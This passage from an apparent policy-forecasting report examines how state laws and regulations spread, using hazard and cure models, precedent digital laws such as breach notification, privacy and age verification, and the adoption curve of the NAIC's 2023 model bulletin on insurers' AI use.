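where S(t) is the share of states that lack the law after t years, π is the share that will never adopt it, and S₀(t) is the share of eventual adopters that have not adopted yet. S₀(t) shrinks to zero over time, so S(t) levels off at π, and the share of states with the law can't rise above 1 − π. With a hazard rate of 5 percent and no permanent holdouts, 87 percent of states have the law after forty years. If 40 percent of states will never adopt it, the figure is 52 percent, and it will never pass 60.

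Some laws have permanent or nearly permanent holdouts. Mallinson and Jansa cite the Health Care Compact, an agreement among states to ask Congress for its authority over health care, proposed in response to the Affordable Care Act. Only four states, all conservative, had joined when Karch and colleagues studied it. A model with a constant hazard rate above zero would predict that all 50 eventually join.

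Estimating π is hard before the spread has finished, because a state that will never adopt looks the same as one that will adopt in fifteen years. The next table compares two imaginary laws, one that every state will eventually pass, at 3 percent a year, and one that only 20 states will ever pass, at 10 percent a year.

| Years since the law began | Adopters if all 50 states will eventually adopt, at 3% a year | Adopters if only 20 states will ever adopt, at 10% a year |
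|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 8 |
| 10 | 13 | 13 |
| 20 | 23 | 18 |
| 30 | 30 | 19 |

After ten years the two laws have the same number of adopters, and chance variation would hide the small difference in how adoption grew. But the correct forecasts for year thirty are 30 states for one law and 19 for the other.

Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe a test for whether a ceiling estimate is trustworthy. It divides the estimated share of eventual adopters that have not yet acted by the share of all states that lack the law, and the result should be below 5 percent. For the law with 20 eventual adopters, the result is 47 percent after ten years and does not fall below 5 percent until year 34. The threshold comes from medicine, and a forecaster might accept a looser one, but even getting below 20 percent would take about 20 years.

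Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Parametric Framework for Assessing and Estimating Sufficient Follow-up Time in Cure Models* that short follow-up often makes the share that will never have the event look too large, because late cases have not happened yet. For laws, this makes the estimated ceiling on adoption too low. But the bias is not dependable enough to correct for. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues cite a reanalysis of six cancer trials at an earlier and a later date, in which early cure-model estimates of average survival sometimes differed substantially from later ones, in an unpredictable direction.

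A flat stretch in the curve is weaker evidence of a ceiling than it looks. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024) warns that judging by eye whether a curve has levelled off can lead researchers to overestimate the share that will never have the event. By Berry and Berry's dates, 12 states had a lottery by 1975, and only Vermont joined in the next five years. A forecaster in 1980 could reasonably have concluded that lotteries had stopped at 13 states, but 14 more states adopted them in the next six years. *The Geography, Economics, and Politics of Lottery Adoption* dates some adoptions differently but has the same pause, with 14 states by 1975, none added in the late 1970s, and 18 more in the 1980s.

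Mallinson and Jansa think policy researchers should use cure models more, mainly once adoptions have reached a true plateau. They add that a state the model classes as a permanent holdout may still adopt if its politics change.

### Re-estimating the model as adoptions arrive

Mallinson and Jansa also tested how much an event history model changes as the data grow. For each of their 83 policies that reached at least 42 states, they first fitted the model to the data up to the fifth year in which any state adopted. They then added the next year with an adoption and refitted it, repeating this to the end of the record. For lotteries, the first model covered 1964 to 1973 and included five adopters, though Berry and Berry list seven by then. The last ran to 2013 and included 44. Every model had the same predictors, including the share of neighbouring states that had adopted, the ideology of earlier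 adopters compared with the state's own, divided government, income and population.

With fewer than about 20 adoptions, the estimated effect of neighbours often changed substantially from one model to the next, and some estimates switched between positive and negative. Five were close to −100 when only a handful of states had adopted, a sign that there were too few data to fit the model at all. After about 20 adoptions, the estimates levelled off.

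Statistical significance did not settle in the same way. Researchers conventionally call an effect significant when its p-value, the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if there were really none, is below 0.05. Mallinson and Jansa expected p-values to fall and stabilize as adoptions accumulated, and report that this "proved to be completely wrong". For 61 of the 83 policies, the neighbour effect was never significant in any version of the model. The other 22 behaved in different ways:

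- For lotteries, the effect became significant in the second model and stayed so.
- For tougher shoplifting penalties, it was significant in the second model only, and the p-value later rose above 0.9.
- For laws protecting victims of sex crimes during trials, it was not significant with 30 adopters, then became significant, lost significance at 40 adopters, and regained it at 48.

The estimates for ideology varied less, but their p-values were just as erratic. For laws against hazing, ideology was significant only while the number of adopters was between 16 and 19. A researcher who studied these laws then would have published a finding that researchers a few years earlier or later could not have reproduced. Mallinson and Jansa got very similar results from the Cox model, another common type, so the choice of regression does not explain the instability.

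Berry and Berry's finding that states are more likely to adopt a lottery when their neighbours have one was based on 27 adopters, and it still held when 17 more were added. The coefficient settled at about 3 and shrank steadily in models that included years after 1988. A coefficient of 3 means that a state whose neighbours all have lotteries has about 20 times the odds of adopting one as a state whose neighbours have none (e^3 is about 20).

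Hannah and Mallinson concluded in 2018 that medical marijuana laws spread between states with similar ideologies, not between neighbours. When they repeated the analysis with more adoptions for a 2024 book, the effect of ideology had disappeared.

Mallinson and Jansa argue that states' reasons for adopting a law change as it spreads. The first states to act tend to have resources and wide contacts, and the next often follow an influential state in their region or with similar politics. Public opinion and pressure to conform matter more for those in the middle, and the last may adopt only after a change of government. A model fitted to the first ten adopters therefore shows what leads states to adopt early, which may have little to do with why the thirtieth adopts.

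The figure of 20 adoptions is a rough guide. Mallinson and Jansa read it off a graph and decline to set a minimum number of adopters. The figure comes only from policies that reached 42 states or more, so the test cannot show whether estimates ever settle for laws that stop at 15 states.

### Laws with fewer than 20 adopters

Tobey and colleagues counted 12 adopters of companion-chatbot laws as of 1 September 2026, too few for stable estimates. A regression on those 12 might find that neighbours have a large effect or none, and neither result would be a sound basis for a forecast. The effects of party control and distance that DellaVigna and Kim estimated from hundreds of laws are a better starting point, although AI laws may not spread like the average law.

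Mallinson and Jansa endorse a compromise that Kreitzer and Boehmke proposed in 2016, a model that estimates common effects from many policies but gives each policy its own baseline adoption rate. The baseline for a law with few adoptions stays close to the average for other laws, and it moves toward the law's own record as that record grows.

The forecast of the total is just as uncertain. The models in this table fit the only two counts, 2 states at the end of 2025 and 12 by September 2026, equally well, but they give very different numbers for the end of 2027. The calculations treat 2026 as complete and ignore the states whose legislatures did not meet.

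| Model | New adopters in 2027 | Total at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard of 21 percent, 50 potential adopters | 8 | 20 |
| Imitation only (b of 2.0), 50 potential adopters | 23 | 35 |
| Constant hazard of 77 percent, 15 potential adopters | 2 | 14 |

None of the three is absurd. The b of 2.0 lies between Boushey's average for child welfare policies and his figure for Amber Alerts, and plenty of laws have stopped at about 15 states. A forecaster can't choose between them using the chatbot data, so the forecast should be a mixture, weighted by how often earlier laws followed each pattern. Two or three new laws in the 2027 sessions would count heavily against the imitation model, and twenty would almost rule out the low ceiling.

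## What do earlier digital laws suggest?

States have regulated data and software for more than twenty years, so forecasters have closer precedents for AI rules than the average state law. Four kinds of law have a usable record. Breach notification laws require companies to tell people when someone has obtained their personal data. Comprehensive privacy laws give consumers rights over the data that companies hold about them. Biometric laws restrict the collection of fingerprints, face scans and similar data. Age verification laws require pornography websites to check that visitors are adults.

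| Law | First adopter | States after 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | Latest count | Average yearly hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach notification | California, 2002 | 1 | 38 | 46 | 50 (2018) | 20% |
| Consumer privacy | California, 2018 | 1 | 13 | not yet reached | 24 (July 2026) | 7% |
| Biometric privacy | Illinois, 2008 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 (May 2024) | 0.3% |
| Age verification | Louisiana, 2022 | 19 | not yet reached | not yet reached | 27 (September 2026) | 18% |

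The counts include the first adopter, use the year each law was signed, and run to the end of the second, fifth or tenth calendar year after the first adoption. The breach notification years come from Hamilton's (2025) list of each state's original statute, except Colorado's. Hamilton dates Colorado's law to 2018, but Stevens (2007), in *Information Security and Data Breach Notification Safeguards*, names Colorado among 35 states that already had one in January 2007.

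DellaVigna and Kim find a general rate of spread of 5 percent a year since the 1990s. Breach notification and age verification laws spread about four times as fast, privacy laws slightly faster than the general rate, and biometric laws less than a tenth as fast. Early counts did not predict these differences, since after two years biometric laws had two adopters, while breach notification and privacy laws had one each.

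All four laws are well known partly because they spread or led to lawsuits. *Effective Dates for Broad State Privacy Laws* (Francis and Hales, 2026) lists others that spread less. Washington and Nevada have separate laws on consumer health data, both in effect since March 2024, and no other state on the list has followed. Five states have "age-appropriate design codes", which tell online services how to treat children. The first was California's in 2022, so the hazard rate is about 2 percent a year. The technology industry group NetChoice has sued over three of the five.

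### Breach notification

California's law required businesses and state agencies to tell residents when an unauthorized person had acquired their unencrypted personal data. For two years no other state copied it. In February 2005, the data broker ChoicePoint disclosed a breach affecting 163,000 people, as California's law required, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Security Breach Notification Laws*. Twenty-two of the 49 states without such a law passed one that year, according to Roll Call's *What's a Data Breach?* (2015), a hazard rate of 45 percent. Ten of the remaining 27 followed in 2006, or 37 percent.

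No model fitted to the data at the end of 2004 would have predicted this. But a forecaster could have noticed that the California law would lead to the news stories most likely to make other states want a similar law.

The duty was also simple and easy to copy. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) found in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* that half of the bills that passed went from filing to signature in four months or less. Which state's law applies depends on where the consumer lives, not where the company is, so a national company with customers in California needed a notification process anyway. Many states softened the rule by requiring notice only when the breach was likely to cause harm, and by 2012 only thirteen let individuals sue.

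States can't have been copying a proven success when they passed breach notification laws. Romanosky and colleagues estimated that the laws cut identity theft from breaches by 5.7 percent, but their data run to 2009, by which time 45 states had passed one. Vaaler and Greenwood (2023) followed the laws to 2019 in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* and found no fall in breaches and no lasting fall in the misuse of stolen data.

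The last four states took until 2018 to adopt breach notification laws, but the delay mattered less than it seems because, from September 2012, an amended Texas law required companies doing business in Texas to notify residents of states without one. A forecasting question about whether Alabama residents must receive notice would have resolved six years before one about whether Alabama had adopted a law.

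Dating adoption from when a law took effect can make it look later than it was. Romanosky and colleagues date data breach disclosure laws this way, and show eight states adopting in 2005 and 19 in 2006. Similarly, 13 states had signed privacy laws by the end of 2023, but only five of those laws were in effect.

### Why Virginia's privacy law became the template

California's privacy law is the most famous state privacy law, but other states mostly did not copy it. Legislators passed it quickly in 2018 to keep a stricter measure off the ballot. Voters expanded it in 2020 and created a separate agency to enforce it. Consumers can sue over some data breaches. California has changed the law so often that Francis and Hales leave its amendments off their list "due to volume". A state that wanted to copy it would have had to fund a regulator and keep up with frequent changes to the law.

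Virginia's 2021 privacy law was easier to adopt. Its text drew heavily on a bill that had repeatedly failed in Washington State, where legislators disagreed over whether individuals should be able to sue. Virginia left enforcement entirely to its attorney general and gave companies a "right to cure", which allowed them 30 days to fix a violation before the state could seek penalties. Its main terms, "controller" and "processor", came from European data protection law, so multinational companies already knew them. Amazon and Microsoft supported the law.

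Later legislatures kept the framework and argued over details, such as the right to cure and whether websites must obey an opt-out signal, a browser setting that tells every site not to sell the user's data. This table sorts the 24 states by Francis and Hales's classification.

| | No opt-out signals | Opt-out signals |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent right to cure | Virginia, Utah, Iowa, Tennessee, Indiana, Kentucky, Oklahoma, Alabama | Texas, Nebraska |
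| Right to cure that has ended or will end | none | Colorado, Connecticut, Oregon, Montana, Delaware, New Hampshire, New Jersey, Minnesota, Vermont, Louisiana (signals unclear) |
| No right to cure | Florida, Rhode Island | California, Maryland (signals unclear) |

Virginia's combination spread to seven other states, all of which voted for Donald Trump in 2024. A stricter combination, which Colorado and Connecticut adopted early, has spread mostly to states that voted for Kamala Harris. The 24 states split evenly between the two candidates. The shared framework could therefore cross party lines because each party had its own version. Other states also adopted California's opt-out signal, but added it to laws that were not modelled on California's.

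Later laws are more likely to copy the lightest version that the affected companies will accept and that needs no new agency than the first or best-known law. That version may come from a bill that failed elsewhere. The second and third adopters show which text legislators can pass. This rule rests on few cases, and breach notification partly contradicts it. Stevens describes California's breach law as the model for many later ones, but that law was already short and cheap.

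States adopted comprehensive privacy laws at an uneven pace. Eight passed one in 2023 and seven in 2024. In 2025, states considered hundreds of privacy bills, but *Retrospective* (Francis and Stauss, 2025) noted late in the year that it might end without a new comprehensive law, and the total stayed at 20. Adoption resumed in 2026, when Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont all passed laws between March and June. Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026) describes the new laws as largely following the "familiar consensus" framework.

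Some trackers count 23 states because they leave out Florida, whose law covers only companies with more than $1 billion in revenue.

### Biometric privacy and the cost of lawsuits

Illinois let people sue companies that mishandled their biometric data and recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional one, plus legal fees. Locke Lord's *BIPA Spurs Legislation* (2017) counted more than two dozen class actions in three months, almost all of them against employers that used fingerprint time clocks. Texas passed a biometric law in 2009 and Washington passed one in 2017, but neither law included a right to sue. As of May 2024, Husch Blackwell's *2024 State Biometric Privacy Law Tracker* (2024) still listed only Illinois, Texas and Washington.

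Fear of lawsuits only partly explains why so few states copied the Illinois biometric law. The surge of cases that Locke Lord describes came nine years after the law, and by then only two states had followed it. For most of those years, voters and legislators probably did not care about biometric data. The lawsuits better explain what happened later, when interest grew. CyberScoop describes the Illinois law as the "go-to model" for states drafting new biometric bills, yet according to MultiState's *Facial Recognition Technologies*, no state has matched its reach. A law can therefore be the main model for bills in other states without any of them enacting its text.

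A count of three also understates how far biometric protection spread. Hamilton names thirteen states that had included biometric data in their breach notification laws by 2018, and Colorado added biometric provisions to its general privacy law in 2024. Legislators put the protection into laws they could already pass, without including the Illinois remedy.

### Age verification and its partisan ceiling

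Louisiana's 2022 law made websites liable to lawsuits if more than a third of their content was pornographic and they did not check visitors' ages. Most later laws use the same threshold, although Kansas set it at a quarter. *State laws for adult content* (2026), from AVPA, the trade association for companies that sell age checks, lists 27 states with age-check rules. They include Missouri, where a regulation from the attorney general took effect in 2025, before the legislature passed a statute.

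The age verification rule for pornography sites was narrow, cost states little and affected an industry that few politicians wanted to defend. Private lawsuits did not slow it down, probably because they threaten pornography sites, whereas a biometric law like Illinois's exposes every employer with a fingerprint clock to lawsuits.

Party matters more for age verification laws than for any of the other laws. Of the 31 states that voted for Trump in 2024, 26 have an age verification law, while Virginia is the only one of the other 19 that does. The hazard rate across all states was 26 percent in 2024 and 19 percent in 2025, then dropped to 8 percent in the first nine months of 2026. Adoption slowed mostly because few willing states were left. Only seven Trump-voting states still lacked a law at the start of 2026, and two of them, West Virginia and Iowa, adopted one.

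The remaining five are Alaska, Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, so about 31 is a reasonable guess for the ceiling, though not a hard limit. In Minnesota, which voted for Harris, an attempt to bring a bill to a House vote failed on a 67–67 tie.

In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld Texas's age-verification law in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. National Law Review calls the litigation a key source of legislators' confidence, but 23 states had acted before the decision and only four have since. The decision did more to protect existing laws than to prompt new ones. It lets states require proof of age for content that is obscene to minors (Vance, 2026), but the court did not rule on age checks more broadly (Bloomberg Government, *Companies Face Influx of Conflicting Age Verification Laws*).

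### Police facial recognition

The first table omits bans on police use of facial recognition because most came from cities, and counting every city that could pass one would make the hazard rate close to zero and nearly meaningless. San Francisco passed the first ban in May 2019, and cities including Oakland, Boston and Portland, Oregon, followed within about a year and a half.

Some governments soon loosened their restrictions on police use of facial recognition. Virginia barred local police from using it without the legislature's approval in 2021, then allowed it under conditions in 2022. New Orleans banned it in 2020 but in 2022 let police use it to investigate violent crimes. Vermont kept its ban but made an exception for child sexual exploitation cases. A ban is easy to pass, but the police are a permanent and well-organized opponent, and any serious crime that facial recognition might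 have solved is an argument for repeal. A forecast for this kind of rule needs to estimate separate rates of adoption and repeal.

### Which AI rules resemble which law

Frontier model laws that require companies to report serious AI incidents resemble breach notification laws. A scandal disclosed under one state's law could set off the same kind of rush to pass others. But a breach notice warns particular residents, so each state gains by having its own law. A report to California about a dangerous failure in an AI model is useful everywhere, so a fortieth state has less reason to require another.

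Algorithmic discrimination laws resemble comprehensive privacy laws. Both put continuing duties on businesses across the economy, and both attract heavy lobbying over definitions. Privacy laws spread quickly only after Virginia passed a version that large companies would support. Forecasters should look for a similar version of an algorithmic discrimination law before expecting anything like the eight state privacy laws adopted in 2023, and should expect that version to be weaker than the first such law.

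The Illinois experience applies to any AI rule that lets individuals collect fixed damages. Oregon's chatbot law allows $1,000 per violation, the same as Illinois does for negligence. But most businesses do not run companion chatbots, so Oregon's remedy may meet less resistance than the Illinois one did. Bans on government uses of AI most resemble the facial recognition bans and are probably as easy to reverse.

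Companion-chatbot laws have most in common with age verification laws. Both protect children from a specific kind of online service, and both began spreading immediately. Eight states had an age verification law by the end of the year after Louisiana's, and twelve had a companion-chatbot law by September of the year after the first two. The main difference is that both parties have passed chatbot laws, so the ceiling of about 31 states for age verification laws does not carry over. Chatbot laws are also less legally secure, because they regulate ordinary conversation, which the *Paxton* decision does not cover. AI companies also have more influence with legislators than pornography sites do.

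These precedents also narrow the forecast for 2027. By Tobey and colleagues' count, 38 states had no companion-chatbot law in September 2026. If those states adopted laws at the average rate for age verification, about 7 would do so in 2027, bringing the total to 19. At the rate for breach notification in 2006, the second year of its rapid adoption, 14 would do so, bringing the total to 26.

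## How fast did the insurance commissioners' AI bulletin spread, and where did it stop?

Insurance regulators spread an AI rule without going through legislatures, which most of the laws in the previous section had to do. On 4 December 2023 the NAIC approved a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, and within sixteen months 23 states and the District of Columbia had issued it. Over the next fifteen months only Hawaii joined them, bringing the total to 25 of 51 jurisdictions.

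### What the bulletin asks of insurers

In the United States, the states do most of the insurance regulation. The members of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) are the chief insurance regulators, usually called commissioners, of the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five territories. They draft common standards in committees and vote on them in a full session called the plenary.

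The commissioners agreed on a short set of AI principles in 2020, and in 2023 a committee of 15 states, led by Maryland's commissioner with Colorado's and Iowa's as vice-chairs, published a draft of the bulletin and took two rounds of comments (NAIC, 2023). The final vote was unanimous, according to JD Supra's *States Continue to Develop Law and Guidance in This Area*. But the vote did not commit commissioners to issue the bulletin in their own jurisdictions, and about half never have.

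NAIC (2023) published the bulletin as a template with blanks for the state's name and the numbers of its own laws. A commissioner who issues it reminds insurers that the law applies to their decisions whether or not they use AI. The template cites laws on unfair trade practices, claims handling, corporate governance, property and casualty rates, and investigations of insurers' conduct. It defines its central term, "adverse consumer outcome," as a decision that harms a consumer by violating standards the state's insurance department already enforces.

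The main addition is a written programme that every insurer should keep for the AI it uses in regulated decisions such as pricing, underwriting and claims. Senior managers who answer to the board should run the programme. The insurer should keep an inventory of its predictive models, check their results for errors and unfair discrimination, and watch for "model drift", the loss of accuracy when conditions no longer match the data used to build a model. It should tell consumers when AI is in use. Before buying data or models from a vendor, it should investigate the vendor and, where possible, get a contract that gives it audit rights and commits the vendor to cooperate with regulators. Controls can be lighter for systems that could do less harm.

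The last part lists the records that examiners may request, including the written programme, test results and vendor contracts. It closes by stating that the goal "is not to prescribe specific practices", and an insurer may show in other ways that it obeys the law. Cole, Fier and Marzen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation*, think the bulletin should also specify how often to test models, set baseline tests for fairness and accuracy, and suggest wording for notices to consumers. Without those details, insurers have less guidance but probably also less to object to.

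### Half the states, then almost none

The NAIC (2026) keeps a dated list of adopters, beginning with Alaska on 1 February 2024. The latest version runs to 1 May 2026, and the total was still 25 on 1 July, according to NAIC's *Executive (EX) Committee and Plenary, Aug. 14, 2026, Minutes* (2026). The last column of this table leaves out California, Colorado, New York and Texas, which the NAIC lists as having their own insurance rules or guidance.

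| Months since the NAIC's vote | New adopters | Total | Hazard rate, all 51 | Hazard rate without the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 12 | 12 | 24% (12 of 51) | 26% (12 of 47) |
| 7–12 | 7 | 19 | 18% (7 of 39) | 20% (7 of 35) |
| 13–18 | 5 | 24 | 16% (5 of 32) | 18% (5 of 28) |
| 19–24 | 0 | 24 | 0% (0 of 27) | 0% (0 of 23) |
| 25–31 | 1 | 25 | 4% (1 of 27) | 4% (1 of 23) |

The hazard rate was 37 percent in the first year (19 of 51), 16 percent in the second (5 of 32) and 4 percent in the next seven months. Without the four states, the figures are 40, 18 and 4 percent. The first-year rate is more than seven times the 5 percent that DellaVigna and Kim estimate for state laws since the 1990s, and not far below the 45 percent for breach notification laws in 2005, the year of the ChoicePoint scandal.

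The half-yearly adoption rates fall only slightly for eighteen months and then drop almost to zero, although the yearly rates make the decline look gradual. Suppose each of the 27 jurisdictions that had not adopted the bulletin by June 2025 had kept a 16 percent chance of adopting it every six months, independently of the others. The chance of seeing at most one adoption by July 2026 would then have been below one in a thousand, so something other than chance stopped the spread.

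The curve has the shape of a Bass model with outside pressure, a ceiling and no imitation. If 26 jurisdictions were ever going to adopt, and each had a 71 percent chance of doing so in any year, the expected totals at the five dates in the table would be 12, 18, 22, 24 and 25. The actual totals were 12, 19, 24, 24 and 25. This is consistent with commissioners responding to the NAIC's vote, which reached them all on the same day, and paying little attention to one another.

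The ceiling of 26 is less certain than the good fit suggests. Fitting the same model to only the first eighteen months gives a ceiling of about 32. The spread of state lotteries also paused for about five years before resuming.

Published adoption dates also need checking. Cole and colleagues count 15 adoptions in the first half of 2024, but the NAIC's dates give 13. The extra two appear to be Delaware and New Jersey, which both acted in February 2025. The law firm Quarles, in *Nearly Half of States Have Now Adopted NAIC Model Bulletin* (2025), dates Nebraska's adoption almost four months too early and Rhode Island's a year too late. These two errors cancel out in a count at six months.

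### Why it stopped near half

The bulletin spread quickly because commissioners could issue it without legislation. Nevada's commissioner issued it in February 2024, though the state's legislature had no regular session that year. Five of the 25 adoptions came in November or December, when most legislatures are not sitting. The best comparison is with amendments approved at the same NAIC meeting. They revise a model act on guaranty associations, the funds that pay claims when an insurer fails. Adopting them requires changing a statute, and only 10 jurisdictions had done so by July 2026.

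But the bulletin being easy to issue can't explain why it stopped spreading, since issuing it is no harder for Ohio than it was for Michigan. The four states with their own rules explain only a small part of why it stopped. Leaving them out raises the share of jurisdictions that adopted the bulletin from 49 to 53 percent, and 22 states still have neither the bulletin nor a listed substitute. The "own rules" of Texas and California are bulletins from 2020 and 2022, which need not have stopped either department from issuing a newer one. Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026) reports that California's insurance department is surveying insurers about AI and will hold a public workshop on 15 December to help decide whether further safeguards or guidance are necessary.

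The 22 states that did not adopt the bulletin include Alabama, Florida, Georgia, Louisiana, Mississippi, South Carolina and Tennessee, all in the South. In the Northeast, ten of the twelve jurisdictions from Maine to the District of Columbia issued it, and New York, one of the other two, has its own rules. Leaving out the four states with their own rules, 13 of the 17 jurisdictions that voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 adopted the bulletin (76 percent), compared with 12 of the 30 that voted for Donald Trump (40 percent). This partisan gap is much smaller than the one for age verification laws, and because region and party overlap, 47 jurisdictions are too few to separate their effects.

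Both patterns fit research on the NAIC's other work. In *The market for model laws*, Alexander, Grace and Luo (2025) traced how 197 NAIC model laws spread between states. They found that the NAIC is central to the network and has grown more influential over time, and that states follow their geographic and ideological neighbours. They found no significant effect from various characteristics of the states themselves.

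States that had taken part in the NAIC's surveys of how car, home and life insurers use AI issued the bulletin more often. Of the 15 states that had joined at least one survey before the vote, 10 issued it (67 percent), compared with 15 of the other 36 jurisdictions (42 percent). With numbers this small the difference could be chance, but a forecaster could have known in December 2023 which states had taken part.

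Some commissioners may have seen no need for the bulletin, because it restates existing law and a department can ask an insurer for the same records without it. Florida and Louisiana, which have not issued the bulletin, do something close to this. Both are among the 12 states testing the NAIC's new method for examining insurers' AI, and Florida's commissioner chairs the committee responsible for the NAIC's AI work. Alexander and colleagues found that states are more likely to adopt model laws that differ from what they already have, which would make them less likely to adopt a bulletin that mostly repeats existing law. This evidence is circumstantial, because a commissioner who dislikes regulating AI would also decline to issue the bulletin.

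The adoption rate since the spread stopped is the better guide to the next year. Between March 2025 and July 2026, one of the 27 jurisdictions that had not yet adopted the bulletin did so. That is a hazard rate of about 3 percent a year, which implies less than one new adopter in 2027. Reports of interest from other states should not change the forecast much. In April 2026, an NAIC representative said that several more states were considering similar measures (Hilton, 2026, *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails*), but the total had not changed by July. The rate is unlikely to be exactly zero, because a new commissioner could change a state's position without legislation.

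### What adopters changed, and Colorado's stricter route

Quarles found that the first 24 adopters made little or no material change to the text. They differed mostly in the type of document they issued. Virginia used an administrative letter, Washington a technical advisory and Hawaii a memorandum from the commissioner. The NAIC's list does not show whether each state kept every element, so finding out which states adopted a particular part of the bulletin requires reading their individual texts.

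Connecticut made the clearest addition to the bulletin. The law firm Locke Lord (2024) reported that insurers based there must certify every year, from 1 September 2024, that they comply, and called the state an outlier among the early adopters. An insurer elsewhere might have to show its written programme only if an examiner asks.

Colorado had already taken a stricter route. A 2021 law bars insurers from using external consumer data and algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate, and the state's insurance division has been applying it one line of insurance at a time. Its Regulation 10-1-1 began with life insurers and took effect in November 2023, three weeks before the NAIC's vote. As Cole and colleagues explain, it applies to data, such as lifestyle indicators, that supplement or replace traditional underwriting factors. A life insurer must have a governance framework for determining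 whether its data and models cause unfair racial discrimination, must remedy any it finds, and remains responsible for what its vendors supply. In October 2025 the division extended the regulation to car and health insurers.

The bulletin encourages insurers to test for unfair discrimination, while Colorado requires them to check for it and correct any they find. No other state on the NAIC's list has a comparable regulation. New York came closest with a circular letter on underwriting and pricing, which is guidance. Locke Lord described the January 2024 draft as combining parts of the bulletin with parts of Colorado's regulation, and New York issued the final version that July. After five years, Colorado's approach has one partial imitator, while the bulletin gained 24 adopters in sixteen months.

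One reason is probably the work involved. Colorado needed a statute, then more than two years to bring its first regulation into force and almost two more to extend it. A state copying the whole scheme would have to start with its legislature.

Colorado's commissioner, Michael Conway, has been pressing for a national version. In an August interview with S&P Global Market Intelligence (2026) about the case for an NAIC model law on AI, he argued that insurance regulators need to keep moving because other state or federal bodies regulate insurance badly. *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers* (Hilton, 2025) described his colleagues in autumn 2025 as being in two camps over whether to go beyond the bulletin. The National Council of Insurance Legislators has its own proposed AI model act (NAIC, *Meeting Summary Report*, 2025). Approval of either model would bring Colorado's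 ideas to more states, but their legislatures would still have to act.

### Models that need a legislature, and models with a penalty

The NAIC regularly reports how many jurisdictions have adopted its recent models, including models that few or none have adopted. The next table combines counts from the August minutes with older counts from NAIC (2026), which is current as of 9 March. The hazard rates assume 51 potential adopters.

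| NAIC model | Approved | Adopters in 2026 | Average yearly hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding company act, amendments on group capital and liquidity | Late 2020 | 49 | 46% |
| Insurance Data Security Model Law | Late 2017 | 28 | 9% |
| AI bulletin | December 2023 | 25 | 23% |
| Pet Insurance Model Act | Summer 2022 | 16 | 9% |
| Guaranty association act, amendments | December 2023 | 10 | 8% |
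| Lender-placed property insurance act | Spring 2021 | 3 | 1% |
| Mortgage guaranty act, amendments | Summer 2023 | 0 | 0% |

The two reports cover 15 models, including the bulletin. The other 14 have a median of 13 adopters. The bulletin has more adopters than nine of them, although most are older.

The Insurance Data Security Model Law is the closest comparison by subject. Among other things, it requires insurers and other licensed businesses to notify the commissioner of cybersecurity events. Adopting it requires legislation, and it took more than eight years to reach 28 jurisdictions. The bulletin reached 24 in sixteen months and then stopped. Skipping the legislature made the bulletin spread much faster, but so far not further. The data security law has also stalled for now, with the same count in March and July 2026.

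Legislatures altered the data security law more than commissioners altered the bulletin. According to the NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee Aug. 14, 2026, Minutes* (2026), Virginia regulator Michael Peterson described fragmented notification requirements across the 28 jurisdictions. The NAIC plans a single online form to cover all the variations. Peterson suggested the form could persuade the remaining states to pass the law, because it would reduce work for companies that already have to comply elsewhere.

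The holding company amendments did far better than anything else on the list, and accreditation may be the reason. The NAIC accredits insurance departments that meet standards for financial regulation. Other states rely on an accredited department's financial examinations, so if a department lost its accreditation, its home insurers could face repeated examinations by other states. Some model laws are a condition of accreditation, and Alexander and colleagues found that states are more likely to adopt those.

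The amendments concern the finances of insurance groups, the kind of subject accreditation covers. The count of 49 isn't proof that accreditation was the cause, and the rate would be 33 percent instead of 46 if the five territories belong in the risk set. Still, the contrast with the bulletin is large, and a commissioner loses nothing by ignoring the bulletin.

A forecaster considering the next NAIC model on AI should therefore ask what a state must do to adopt it and what happens if the state does not. Models that need legislation and carry no penalty have typically spread at 8 or 9 percent a year, when they spread at all. A bulletin can reach half the country in little more than a year, though this is based on a single case.

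### The examiners' questionnaire and the vendors

Since the bulletin, the NAIC has been developing a common set of forms that examiners can use to ask about an insurer's AI, its governance and the data behind its models. It first called the forms the AI Systems Evaluation Tool and renamed them the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement in 2026. Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* (2026) lists the 12 states in the pilot: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Four of these states have not issued the bulletin.

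According to the NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026), the pilot ran from March to September 2026, and examiners used the forms in both financial and market conduct examinations. Industry groups had criticized the project heavily (Hilton, *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*). Regulators responded in part by clarifying that the tool creates no new governance requirements (Fenwick, *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States*). The NAIC also broadened the pilot's scope (Law360, *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*). It planned two more comment rounds in the autumn and aimed to adopt a final version at its Fall National Meeting.

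The supplement could spread without leaving dated adoptions to count. The pilot states use it under their existing authority to examine insurers, and departments don't have to announce when they start sending the forms to companies. A forecasting question would need to name a visible event, such as a department's public statement that it uses the supplement, or rely on a list from the NAIC.

A separate group is drafting a framework for companies that sell data and models to insurers, which the bulletin reaches only through their contracts with insurers. Under the draft, vendors whose products property and casualty insurers use for pricing and underwriting would register with regulators and attest that they comply. By August 2026 the group had received 11 comment letters. Commenters objected that vendors would have to certify compliance they can't control, that confidentiality would vary between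 states, and that registration might not really be voluntary if insurers could not use an unregistered vendor's product. Others wanted an objective definition of a "material change" or said the framework would duplicate existing filings. The group hoped to have a version ready for possible adoption at the Fall National Meeting.

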